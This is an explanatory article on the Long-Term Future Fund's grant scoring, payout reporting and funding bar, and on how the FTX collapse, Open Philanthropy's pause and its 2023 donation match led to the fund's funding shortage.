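# The Long-Term Future Fund's grant reports and its 2023 funding shortage

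## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose and reported its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 to 2026, in its later years mostly for work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). EA Funds, which pools donations and has specialists decide where the money goes, ran it alongside sister funds for other causes. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Few other funders made grants in AI safety when the LTFF started, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), EA Funds' announcement of the fund's closure.

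At a question-and-answer session in December 2020, the people running the Long-Term Future Fund said they aimed to improve "the long-term trajectory of civilization". In practice, the fund made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, above all those from advanced AI and from pandemics. This aim is based on longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on far-future generations deserve great moral weight.

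### Managers, applicants and donors

Nearly all fund managers, who evaluated applications and voted on them, worked part-time. In 2020 there were five, all volunteers. By mid-2023 there were four permanent managers and five temporary "guest" managers, most with demanding jobs elsewhere. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, estimated that managers usually spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, and thought this was falling. Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, was then its only full-time employee. Oliver Habryka, a manager who also runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

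The part-time arrangement was partly deliberate. EA Funds explained in the closure announcement that it wanted grantmakers who spent most of their time on the kind of work they were funding, such as running organisations or doing technical research. It thought a full-time grantmaker loses touch with the work and rarely develops a deep view of any one field. But the arrangement made the fund slower, and in an advertisement for a full-time chair, the Long-Term Future Fund conceded that part-time managers also made it less reliable and less consistent. Bergal was blunter and took a fair share of the blame, saying that the chair had become a bottleneck as managers turned over quickly and applications multiplied, and that a "lively epistemic forum" had turned into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

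Much of the load came from a change that Bergal had pushed through. Until 2021 the fund ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. It then switched to a form that anyone could fill in at any time. Bergal called the LTFF the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker in its area and thought the open form had given it access to good projects that other funders never saw. But Parikh looked through roughly 200 applications in September 2023 and estimated that at least half of the applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community. A former manager, commenting beneath Bergal's reflections, said that one reason for not coming back was a growing scepticism about a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision.

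Most grants were small and went to people at an early stage. A typical grant paid a stipend for living costs to someone retraining in AI safety or trying out a research idea for a few months. The average grant between March 2022 and March 2023 was $34,600. Habryka gave practical reasons for this focus in the 2020 session, arguing that the managers' light evaluation process suited small projects but could not hold a large organisation to account, and that supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year would use up almost the whole budget at the time. Another manager thought a funder willing to take risks on people was particularly useful because employers avoid uncertain hires, since firing is painful, and a grant for independent work lets a promising but unproven applicant build up something to show them.

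The fund's money came mainly from individual donors and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this area (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the money over the fund's history, and about 45% in 2022. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the LTFF. In 2023 the two organizations began to separate, and Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants with a temporary offer to match other people's donations.

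### From application to decision

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, in which Parikh and Linchuan Zhang, another manager, explained how the fund decided on applications. Each application went to a principal investigator, the manager responsible for assessing its benefits, drawbacks and cost, who gave it a score between −5 and +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. If the average exceeded the bar, also called the funding threshold, the fund approved the grant. The bar had historically ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 and stood at 2.9 when Parikh and Zhang wrote. Managers gave some applications a desk rejection, which meant turning them down after a first look, without a full evaluation.

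ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes almost the same procedure at a related fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. It adds that the investigator writes an assessment, which the other managers read before they score. The LTFF probably worked the same way, in which case the other managers had already read a colleague's case for or against an application, and their scores were not independent. After approval, due diligence checks whether a charity can properly make the payment. Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds, did this for the LTFF.

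If three managers score a hypothetical application at 4, 2.5 and 2, its average is 2.83. It would be funded with the bar at 2.5 but rejected with the bar at 2.9. A fourth manager's score of 3.2 would raise the average to 2.93, enough to clear the higher bar. With three managers voting, one manager changing a score by 1.2 points moves the average by 0.4, the difference between the two bars.

The number of people voting therefore matters a good deal, and for an ordinary decision in 2023 it was very small, though the managers' accounts of it differ. In Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang said that "~2-3" evaluators rated each application. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, added that the number tended to be higher when an application was close to the bar or a mistake would be serious. But Habryka, in the same discussion, described the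 vast majority of grants as the work of one manager, with a sanity check from the chair, and Bergal had written much the same that summer. The accounts are consistent if the chair's check counted as a second rating, though none of the managers said so.

The scores also had no fully settled meaning. When a reader of the August post asked whether zero meant something specific, one manager replied that, in principle, it meant that making the grant was equivalent to burning the money, and that a negative score meant the project would do net harm even before counting its cost. In practice, this manager usually gave a low positive score to a project they weakly suspected was slightly harmful, so that colleagues with more confidence in it could outvote them. Another manager did give negative scores in such cases, but offered to change or delete them if others felt strongly.

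These habits can decide a grant. Suppose two managers score an application at 5 and 2.5, and a third has a mild worry that it is harmful. If the third manager expresses that worry as a 1, the average is 2.83. If they express it as a −1, the average is 2.17, below even the bar of 2.5. The fund briefly tried weighted votes, which might have dealt with this, but the manager who mentioned the trial could not recall why it was dropped. One rule did not depend on the average. Parikh and Zhang wrote that the fund would always refuse projects that its managers believed to be harmful on balance, however much money it had.

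Managers scored applications most carefully near the bar. They were generally trying to judge how likely an application was to reach it, and did not explicitly estimate how much good each dollar would do. Once an application looked clearly good enough or clearly not, they had little reason to spend limited time deciding between a 3.8 and a 4.3. This helps when working out what the fund could not afford, because the applications that a change in budget would affect got the closest attention. But a score of 4 does not mean that a project is twice as valuable as one with a score of 2.

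### The bar and the marginal grant

By default, the fund did not save donations for future years. If donations were unexpectedly high in August, the managers might spread the money over the following months, but they would not usually hold it longer. They said that they were not experts in the timing of philanthropy, that donors could invest the money better than they could, and that donors had complained in the past about funds holding on to cash. A large foundation with an endowment can keep its standard for grants steady through a bad year, but at the LTFF a fall in donations led fairly directly to a higher standard or to managers sending applicants to other funders.

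A marginal grant is one so close to the bar that a little more or less money determines whether the fund makes it. An application that falls just short for lack of money is a near miss. Parikh and Zhang wanted donors to think about these cases because people who give to a charity tend to picture its average project, or its best one. The best projects would get money anyway, so an extra donation pays for the best project not yet funded.

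Zhang described a common type of application, in which a student near the end of a degree at an Ivy League or comparable university, or a recent graduate, asks for money to do independent research in an important field. The student's mentor, perhaps a fairly prominent AI safety researcher, is excited about the project, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. There is some evidence of commitment, such as attendance at reading groups or conferences, and of above-average ability, "but nothing exceptional". Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall a bit below a bar of 2.5 and just above a bar of 2.0. It would rate higher with a better track record and lower if there were rumours of dishonesty.

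Some managers might find a marginal applicant's proposal weak and value the grant mainly for what the applicant might do later in their career. So the managers did not necessarily all admire the marginal projects they could not afford to fund.

### A divided vote

The managers regularly disagreed, which the averages don't show. When asked in September 2023 what divided them, Zhang listed grants with both a high upside and a high downside, unusually large stipend requests, and research that one manager thought might be vital and another thought useless for reducing the risk. Eth saw more disagreement over work whose benefits were indirect, such as outreach or forecasting. Habryka guessed that the most controversial grants were those that risked bad publicity and those meant to help people reason better, but warned that there wasn't much evidence because so few applications now got a real discussion.

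The Long-Term Future Fund gave $99,330 for a year to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that builds and maintains websites and other online infrastructure for people working in AI safety or trying to enter it. Of this, $66,000 went to stipends, and the rest paid for software, web domains and other costs. The organisation was involved in about 15 projects, including a map of the field and a large introductory website. One volunteer already working on them full-time hoped to move into a paid role.

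*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the managers disagreed about the grant and approved it by a vote. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced that it met the bar. Habryka was excited about the grant, though not about any single project in the bundle. He valued the organisation's history of useful help that is hard to measure. Many people had told him that they had benefited from it, and one of the organisation's leaders had helped moderate the online community around Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI risk. The doubters thought the organisation might be spreading itself too thin. They also questioned the quality of its output and worried that newcomers who met the field through these websites would come away unimpressed.

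Zhang and colleagues connect the result to the fund's general tendency to approve a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. The reasoning comes from hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will achieve little because a few large successes can make up for the rest. If successes are rare and large, strong enthusiasm from one informed person may be a better sign than mild approval from everybody. Averaging already gives an enthusiast some influence, since a 5 and two 2s average 3, which clears a bar of 2.9. It is harder to know whether the other managers also raised their own scores because a colleague was excited. The account of this vote contains no scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the grant cleared the bar narrowly or comfortably.

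The two sceptics here had looked closely and doubted that the grant was good enough. A project passed the bar if its average score was high enough, even if some of the managers who knew it best might have turned it down. Similarly, a near miss could be a project that everyone found fairly good, or one that a single manager badly wanted to fund but could not get approved.

### What the fund published

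The fund's main public record is its series of payout reports, each describing the grants it made in a given period. The report by Zhang and colleagues covers eleven months, in which the fund paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million. The managers accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%), or 23.7% of the 672 that were not desk-rejected. The report explains six grants in about a page each, and a public database lists the others that the fund could disclose.

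The longer explanations are the best evidence of how managers thought, and they are often frank. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes Habryka's account of a $220,000 grant to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. Habryka disagreed strongly with the direction of Turner's research but still ranked the fund's grants to Turner among its best in recent years, because the work was good and had shown Habryka to be at least partly wrong. In the same report, Parikh explains a grant for a workshop run by the AI company Conjecture. Parikh treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, because of concerns about the company and the chance that it would have paid for the workshop anyway.

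But such explanations cover only a small part of the spending. The 2023 report has 15 of them, against 327 grants paid out. The rest of that report is a long table with a name, a one-line summary, an amount and a month for each grant. In many rows the name is "Anonymous", including one for a $250,000 conference. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund to leave their grants out of the report. In the next report, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and 13 for no public report, and together they had received about $1.3 million. Zhang had come to like the practice less, suspecting that some people asked for privacy only because a public funder can be a nuisance, though another manager disagreed.

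The six grants that Zhang and colleagues chose to explain are not a representative sample. They say in a footnote that these grants are probably unlike the fund's average grant and "certainly" unlike its marginal one. The figures also need some care, because the 2023 report gives $12.6 million at the top but $12.16 million paid out in the text, and it lists the same researchers' retreat as costing $72,000 in one place and $54,543 in another.

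The payout reports contain almost nothing about rejected applications. The acceptance figures for 2023–24 imply that the fund turned down about 513 applications after more than a first look, but the reports don't list them or give their scores or the reasons for rejection. Zhang acknowledged that the fund also rarely gave feedback to the people it rejected. The fund had decent reasons not to publish these details. Parikh worried that criticising particular applications would amount to "punching down" and would make applying riskier than applicants had expected. Zhang had also written about projects that looked good on paper but that the fund rejected because of surprising private information. One reader proposed a public database of real applications that the fund would have supported if it had had more money, with their scores, so that donors could fund them instead. Parikh responded with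 a made-up example of an anonymised listing. Rejected projects did eventually appear in public, but only as fictionalised grants, which the Long-Term Future Fund altered to protect the applicants' identities.

The reports had once been much more detailed. In early 2019, when the fund granted about $923,000 in a single round, Habryka wrote at length about individual grants, quoting from the applications and giving both his doubts and his reasons for funding. By the end of that year the managers no longer had time for this, as Habryka explained at the top of *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups*, so they published brief explanations and promised longer ones later. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report still has a signed explanation for every grant, mostly a few paragraphs long. In it Habryka estimated a roughly 40% chance of producing longer versions.

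In November 2021 Bergal and Jonas Vollmer announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that applicants could decline a public report, and that for individuals this would very rarely affect the funding decision. They did not want the prospect of publicity to deter good applicants. A year later the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, which shook confidence in effective altruism's finances. After the collapse, a commenter on the announcement asked whether EA Funds could now see why people hesitated to give to funds that did not disclose where the money went. Meanwhile EA Funds had launched its database of public grants, and the detailed reports stopped because they took too long to write.

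Bergal defended the trade-off on the grounds that managers could use their time either to explain grants or to make more good ones, and Bergal had always cared more about making good grants. The hope was that individual managers would keep publishing their reasoning unprompted, but Bergal admitted that "in hindsight, it seems obvious" that they wouldn't. The 2023 report was the first detailed one since the report on 2021. Bergal expected detailed reports to be somewhat more frequent from then on, because the fund would have to do more of its own fundraising.

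## The FTX collapse and the first rise of the bar, 2022 to June 2023

For most of 2022 the fund's bar was 2.0, and the fund supported very different kinds of projects. The public table in the report by Bergal and colleagues lists an April grant of $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, for a new academic group's salaries and overheads. In June the fund gave $316,000 to MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with established mentors. Parikh explained that when MATS began, junior researchers had very few ways to try out this work, and some found mentors through cold emails or conferences.

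Grants to individuals were much smaller. Dan Valentine received $25,000 in September to spend a year moving into technical alignment research, and Ondrej Bajgar received $11,579 to support two years of a PhD in AI safety at Oxford. The fund also made some stranger grants, including $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem (how to build an AI system that will let people switch it off) and $15,000 for a science fiction or fantasy novel based on the effective altruism community. The table doesn't include scores, so a reader can't tell which of these grants only just cleared 2.0.

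### The Future Fund

In February 2022 a team led by Nick Beckstead launched the Future Fund, a large new source of money for longtermist projects. Its launch announcement described it as part of the FTX Foundation, which got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. The Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million by the end of 2022, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Future Fund*. By comparison, the LTFF paid out $12.16 million in the sixteen months to April 2023.

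The Future Fund moved fast. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth about $20 million. So in roughly four months it had committed more to AI than the LTFF paid out for all causes in sixteen. (The EA Forum entry puts its lifetime grants at only about $100 million, perhaps because the higher figure includes investments.)

Many of these grants were the kind the LTFF usually made. The Future Fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. They recommended projects, which the staff screened mainly for possible harm, usually within 72 hours. Regrantors recommended 60 of the 76 AI grants. Across all causes, 110 of their 168 grants were for less than $50,000. An early-career researcher who wanted a few months' stipend in mid-2022 could therefore apply to the LTFF or hope that a regrantor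 would notice them.

In the question-and-answer session that Zhang and colleagues held a year later, Zhang thought the LTFF had done more good per dollar than the Future Fund because the Future Fund had been trying to move a lot of money quickly. Zhang was not a neutral judge, but acknowledged that cost-effectiveness had been "much less of a concern" in 2022. Zhang's day job then was looking for longtermist "megaprojects", projects big enough to absorb very large sums.

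FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund shut down the same month, and its team resigned. People who had been living on its grants, or expecting them, now needed money from the remaining funders.

### Open Philanthropy pauses

Open Philanthropy was the most important of these. Within days, Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, published a statement saying that none of the money it directed was in FTX and that it still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist causes over the coming decades. But it would have to raise its bar, because it would now be choosing among many more projects. Its available capital had also fallen over the previous year with the stock market, particularly shares in Meta, which its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded. And the number of people doing longtermist work was still growing.

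Karnofsky did not yet know how far the bar had to rise, so for about a month Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants, especially small ones that seemed very likely to pass whatever standard it settled on. It also set up an application form for people who had lost Future Fund money, but it didn't promise them funding and said it would judge their applications by the same standard as everyone else's.

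Some readers thought this was the wrong reaction. One urged Open Philanthropy to spend much more over the next year. Another pointed out that the people, the ideas and the work of evaluating them were still there, so an extra dollar should achieve more than usual. Others replied that FTX's support did not prove a project was good, and that funding weak projects for years until a new donor appeared would be a poor use of money. One suggested three-month exit grants to help people move on.

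There is a decent theoretical argument against raising the bar too far during a temporary shortage. If a funder expects its bar to be lower next year, a dollar it saves will go to a weaker project than one it is refusing today, so it should spend more now. But when a large sum disappears unexpectedly, the funder has less to spend in both years, and its bar has to rise somewhat in both.

In January 2023 Karnofsky reported that the pause had ended about a month earlier. Open Philanthropy's staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders, and sorted them into tiers. They had then estimated how much they could spend each year to make the money last 20 to 50 years. With a real return of 5%, spending 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in about 20 years, while spending 5.5% makes it last about 50. Using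 these figures and what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", they decided to fund everything in the top four tiers and, under certain conditions, the fifth.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have qualified for the top four tiers, and about 70% for the top five. Karnofsky offered 55% as a reasonable single estimate. He wrote that the remaining 45% had not gone to bad projects, and that total longtermist spending would probably stay flat or rise because so many good projects now had no other funder.

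### From 2.0 to 2.5

The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and kept it there until July 2023. Zhang later said that this increase was a response to the state of funding across the whole longtermist field, whereas the managers made the next one, to 2.9, because they were worried about running out of cash. The fund may therefore have turned down projects in late 2022 that it still had the money to pay for.

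Zhang recalled that in 2021 and 2022 the LTFF had "to some degree" been aiming for a "shared longtermist bar", which in practice meant trying to stay close to Open Philanthropy's. If one funder pays for projects rated 2.1 while another turns away projects rated 2.6, moving money from the first group of projects to the second does more good. Once FTX's money had gone, more projects of the second kind were likely to go unfunded, and an LTFF that kept its bar at 2.0 would be funding weaker projects while better ones went without.

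The argument works only if the money saved can reach the better projects. Anyone could apply to the LTFF, including the Future Fund's former grantees, so money it kept back in November could fund a stronger application in February. The fund did not hold donations for years, though, and it was not going to give them to Open Philanthropy.

According to EA Funds (2023), Bergal set the new level by estimating it "from looking at the funding gaps and marginal resources" in the longtermist field as a whole, meaning which projects lacked money and how much was left to support them. The description includes no calculation. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy and presumably knew its thinking well. But Open Philanthropy didn't finish its new guidance until around the end of December, so if the LTFF's bar went up in November, Bergal can't simply have copied that guidance.

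EA Funds also made a rough estimate of the right level of spending for the Long-Term Future Fund's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. It based the estimate on the share of the Infrastructure Fund's past grants that seemed to meet Open Philanthropy's standard. EA Funds had received only brief advice from Open Philanthropy and had not checked whether Open Philanthropy agreed.

The fund could have paid people less instead of raising its bar. Habryka's rule of thumb had been to set stipends about 30% below what the person could earn in industry, but Habryka began to rethink it after FTX collapsed. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka wrote that funders should perhaps pay substantially less and accept the loss of "a bunch of talent" so that they could better withstand the next shock. But Habryka was very unsure, partly because growing public concern about AI might bring in new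 money. Cutting stipends would have spread the loss across everyone the fund supported, instead of putting all of it on applicants whose scores cleared the old bar but not the new one.

### Twenty-eight per cent of earlier grants

Bergal estimated that if the new bar had applied throughout 2022, the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it approved that year before the increase. This is one of the few published figures on how many projects managers had judged worth funding but would reject under the new bar.

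Bergal's estimate assumes, as Bergal says in the same sentence, that the fund's scores were consistent, so that a 2.3 from March 2022 meant the same as a 2.3 from December. This may not be true, because managers came and went during the year and took most care over scores near the bar, which was then 2.0. The estimate uses a cutoff of 2.5, where a rough score would not have changed the decision.

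Scores may also have risen after the bar did. Managers knew the new bar, so a manager who wanted to fund a project had some reason to score it high enough to pass. If that happened often, a project that scored 2.3 in the spring of 2022 might have scored 2.6 a year later, and the 28% would overstate how much stricter the fund had become in practice. The fund has not published the scores that would show whether this happened.

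The estimate also counts grants, and Bergal gave no equivalent in dollars. The managers score applications one at a time, so they can count grants directly from the scores, but a dollar figure would also depend on things like whether the fund might have offered some applicants less. The share of money saved could differ greatly from the share of grants cut. For example, if the fund had made 100 grants, and the 28 below the new bar averaged $15,000 while the other 72 averaged $40,000, the new bar would have saved only 13% of the money. If the 28 had averaged $60,000 and the rest $25,000, it would have saved nearly half.

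Bergal's 28% isn't directly comparable to Karnofsky's 45%, which is a share of dollars at an organisation that made much bigger grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post allows a closer comparison. Using applications from the previous six months, Parikh and Zhang calculated that funding everything above 2.0 would cost about $7.5 million over half a year, and everything above 2.5 about $5 million, so a third of the money would have gone to projects between the two bars. These 2023 applications are a different set from Bergal's, but they suggest that the first rise in the bar affected a substantial part of the fund's work however it is measured.

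### Ninety applications a month

The fund was also receiving far more applications. It received 211 in 2020, or about 18 a month. The monthly average rose to 35 in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023.

Applications nearly doubled between late 2021 and 2022, and the Future Fund was still making grants for most of 2022, so the collapse of FTX does not explain most of this growth. The open application form probably had a lot to do with it, as did the growth of the field, some of which the LTFF had itself funded. As MATS succeeded in training researchers, the LTFF had more good applications to find money for. Several MATS alumni came back to the fund for stipends to continue research they had begun in the program. In September 2022, Nicky Pochinkov got $50,000 for six months. Jeremy Gillen got $40,000 in October, and a team of four got $167,480 in March 2023.

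The further rise from 69 to 90 came after the collapse, which Bergal thought had brought in additional applicants. Their quality seems to have risen too. Parikh and Zhang reported that before November 2022 the fund had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months, because it hadn't received enough applications above the old bar. By mid-2023 it had received enough to spend that much.

The LTFF was spending more even as it refused projects it would have supported a year earlier. It spent an average of about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, compared with about $760,000 a month over the sixteen months to April. A project that scored 2.3 in the spring of 2023 went unfunded partly because FTX's money had disappeared and partly because it faced better competition, and the fund's figures do not separate the two effects.

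The managers were struggling to keep up. Bergal wrote that each decision had become harder and more important after the collapse, and that at least one manager was overwhelmingly busy dealing with the aftermath. The public table lists 19 grants decided in November 2022, only 3 in December and 13 in January, though the holidays may explain some of the dip. In the September 2023 session, one manager suggested that the higher bar was also slowing decisions, because borderline projects were now better, so mistakes mattered more and managers deliberated for longer. Bergal apologised to applicants and changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss their deadlines and that anyone with an urgent request should also apply elsewhere.

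### A second look at Manifold Markets

Zhang's first substantial investigation for the fund was of a $200,000 grant in February 2022 to Stephen Grugett, James Grugett and Austin Chen. The grant paid for them to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. In notes from that March, Zhang said the grant was mainly an investment in the people. It would bring three roughly Google-level engineers, who already worked well together, into longtermist work. Early users had praised the site, and it was developing much faster than other forecasting projects. Zhang had felt shaky about the decision at first but now felt "really good" about it.

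In June 2023 Zhang added a note, in the report by Bergal and colleagues, saying that Manifold had done as well as expected or slightly better. But the period of very low interest rates and high startup valuations had ended, and effective altruism had lost a large part of its funding, so Zhang considered $200,000 "arguably much more costly now than a year ago". Zhang was more confused about the grant's total value, though still broadly glad that Manifold existed.

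The alternatives to the grant had become more valuable. When the bar was 2.0, turning down Manifold would have freed $200,000 for projects that scored a little over 2.0, but at 2.5 the same money would have gone to better projects. It was enough for eight stipends the size of Dan Valentine's, each covering a year's work. Zhang did not say whether the fund would still have made the grant in 2023.

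Zhang had also recommended a grant to Solomon Sia to look for ways to improve US regulation of prediction markets. Looking back, Zhang thought Sia's links to effective altruism had probably been a mild advantage in 2022 but had become a "moderate liability" in 2023. Sia and a collaborator disagreed and thought these links still helped.

Managers also reconsidered their biosecurity funding. When a reader of the session by Zhang and colleagues asked which past grants they disagreed with, one manager said the LTFF had funded too much biosecurity and not enough AI safety. A colleague replied that most of those grants dated from before the crash, when there was much more money and biosecurity was a more reasonable use of it. The colleague would still fund excellent biosecurity work, but apparently not much else in the field.

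In its 2023 fundraising appeal, EA Funds listed Manifold among a few highlighted grants. It gave the amount and a one-line description but left out Zhang's doubts. To find those, donors had to follow a link to the longer account in the payout report.

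## The fund says it is short of money, July to December 2023

On 3 July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had $992,870.53 in reserves. It had been spending about $1 million a month since March, so the reserves would cover roughly one more month. Bergal disclosed the figure in early August, in the payout report written with colleagues, and wrote that the fund ideally wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

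Zhang had already given donors a milder warning on 25 July, telling readers of Lizka's *Open Thread* (2023), a general discussion page on the EA Forum, that the fund was "somewhat funding constrained". Zhang also asked potential donors to wait a few weeks, until the managers had published documents to help them decide where to give. This was an odd request from a fund with so little cash, and it counts against the idea that the managers were trying to create a panic.

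### Grants on hold

The managers did not know how much money was coming, so they put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above the bar. Bergal expected to make several of them after the fundraising, but also expected the bar to depend more on individual donations from then on. By the time the Long-Term Future Fund published its August post on marginal grants, the bar had risen from 2.5 to 2.9. Parikh and Zhang warned that it would have to rise again if more money did not arrive soon.

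In September, Zhang said the managers were holding applications that scored above the old bar but below the new one, and were trying to refer some of them to other funders. So the hold and the higher bar were probably much the same measure.

The LTFF had raised its bar to 2.5 in response to the whole field's finances, but it raised the bar to 2.9 because it was short of cash itself. In the question-and-answer session by Zhang and colleagues, Zhang said that the shortage had made the LTFF's bar very different from Open Philanthropy's, and that the LTFF's marginal grants were now noticeably better. Zhang expected the two bars to be similar again by about October if the fundraising went well, and was not trying very hard to exceed Open Philanthropy's standard.

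This makes the second rise better evidence that fundable projects were going unfunded. The projects between 2.5 and 2.9 had met a standard that the managers had already tightened once, and nobody had decided that the field could do without them.

A reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not pay for these projects if they were so good. Bergal, who worked there, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Many of the best applicants probably wanted to do AI safety research, for which Open Philanthropy had no open application form at the time. It also had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. Parikh added that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every good application the LTFF could not afford. So if Open Philanthropy did not fund a project on the LTFF's waiting list, we usually can't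 infer anything about the project's quality.

Another reader said the fund appeared to have about $2 million in the bank. Zhang replied that the balance was $1.8 million, but that the managers had already promised part of it to grantees.

### Open Philanthropy replaces its grants with a match

During the shortage, the fund was also losing its most dependable income, the fixed grants from Open Philanthropy. Around the beginning of August, EA Funds announced in an organisational update that these grants would stop. For the next six months, Open Philanthropy would instead add $2 for every $1 that others donated to the LTFF, up to $3.5 million. It made the same offer to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

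Open Philanthropy and EA Funds had close ties. The chairs of both funds worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel, who also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met Parikh regularly to discuss its strategy. Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year. After the Future Fund shut down, both organisations became keener to have a visibly independent grantmaker, and Parikh said that Open Philanthropy's staff had made the first proposals. The chairs agreed to step down, and Parikh would report to a different board member.

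EA Funds wanted applicants to feel free to disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their funding. It also wanted to support work that Open Philanthropy rated less highly. Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy hoped to guard against its blind spots while keeping its money for the projects it thought best, and that donors should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement. According to EA Funds' 29 August appeal, Open Philanthropy also wanted to reduce the risk to its reputation.

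A match suited these aims better than a fixed grant because it made Open Philanthropy's contribution depend on what other people thought of the fund. Under the old arrangement, if a donor gave the LTFF an extra dollar, Open Philanthropy might give it a dollar less and spend that dollar elsewhere. Open Philanthropy also refused to match the largest funders because it did not want the LTFF to replace one dominant donor with another.

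The value of the match depended on what a donor thought of Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, which Zabel said would probably have received the money otherwise. A donor who thought those grants were worthless could count a $1 donation as $3 because of the $2 match, but the match added nothing for a donor who thought they were as good as the LTFF's. Parikh and Zhang therefore told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of something between one and three times as good as the LTFF's marginal grants, with the threshold depending on the donor's view of Open Philanthropy's spending.

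The August appeal gave Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's 2022 funding as 40%, but Bergal and colleagues gave it as about 45%. The 40% may be the figure for the fund's whole history, used by mistake. On an income of around $10 million, the difference would be about $500,000.

At its maximum, Open Philanthropy's match was worth more than the support it replaced, although one reader suspected it was really a final exit grant. If Open Philanthropy provided 40% to 45% of roughly $10 million in 2022, it gave about $2 million to $2.25 million per half-year, compared with a possible $3.5 million under the match. But the LTFF would be better off under the match only if other donors gave more than $1 million in six months, and EA Funds expected them to give about $700,000.

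The separation was also incomplete. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $602,000 in grants for EA Funds' operating expenses, mainly to pay the staff who handled operations and grant logistics.

### How large was the gap?

EA Funds published two calculations of the LTFF's shortfall within about a month of each other. Both covered six months and started from a target of $1 million a month in grants.

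| | Organisational update | August appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Amount wanted | $6.0M | $6.2M |
| Donations expected anyway | $0.72M | $0.70M |
| Match on those donations | $1.44M | $1.40M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.10M |
| Extra donations requested | $1.27M | $2.0M |

In the first calculation, Parikh expected $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to $360,000. That left $640,000 a month uncovered, or $3.84 million over six months. The second shortfall is $260,000 larger. Of this, $200,000 is a contribution to EA Funds' running costs, which LTFF donors had not previously paid. The other $60,000 comes from rounding the six-month total of expected donations down by $20,000, which also removes $40,000 in matching money.

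The two requests to donors are much further apart, mainly because the first does not account for the cap on the match. Parikh divided the monthly gap of $640,000 by three and concluded that the public could fill it by giving an extra $213,000 a month. Over six months, that plus the donations already expected would total about $2 million. Matching it fully would have cost Open Philanthropy $4 million, $500,000 more than it had offered, so the fund would have raised about $5.5 million of its $6 million target. Donors needed to give about $1.78 million more than expected to reach the target.

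The August appeal is correct on this point. The expected $700,000 would use up $1.4 million of the match, leaving $2.1 million. The next $1.05 million in donations would use up the rest, and the last $950,000 or so would be unmatched. By the appeal's figures, then, each early dollar was worth three times as much to the fund as a late one.

The target is a bigger source of uncertainty. EA Funds said that it based the $1 million a month, or $6 million over six months, on the 2.5 bar, so it measured the gap against the standard the fund had used before July. But Parikh and Zhang had just estimated that funding everything above 2.5 would cost about $5 million over six months, and Bergal's goal of $10 million a year implies the same rate. EA Funds did not explain the extra $1 million. With a target of $5 million, the first calculation gives a shortfall of $2.84 million, about a quarter less than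 with $6 million.

Neither calculation subtracts the money the fund already had. This may be reasonable, since the fund owed some of it to grantees, but a donor could not tell from the calculations how much was left over.

### What the managers wanted to fund

The appeal quoted two managers who had been reading applications. One was Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had recently joined and who worked at ARC Evals on safety standards for AI companies. After reviewing a batch of AI safety applications, Chan wanted to fund "like, 1/3-1/2" of them and thought the LTFF could use another $2 million to $3 million. EA Funds added that it was on course to fund a much lower proportion.

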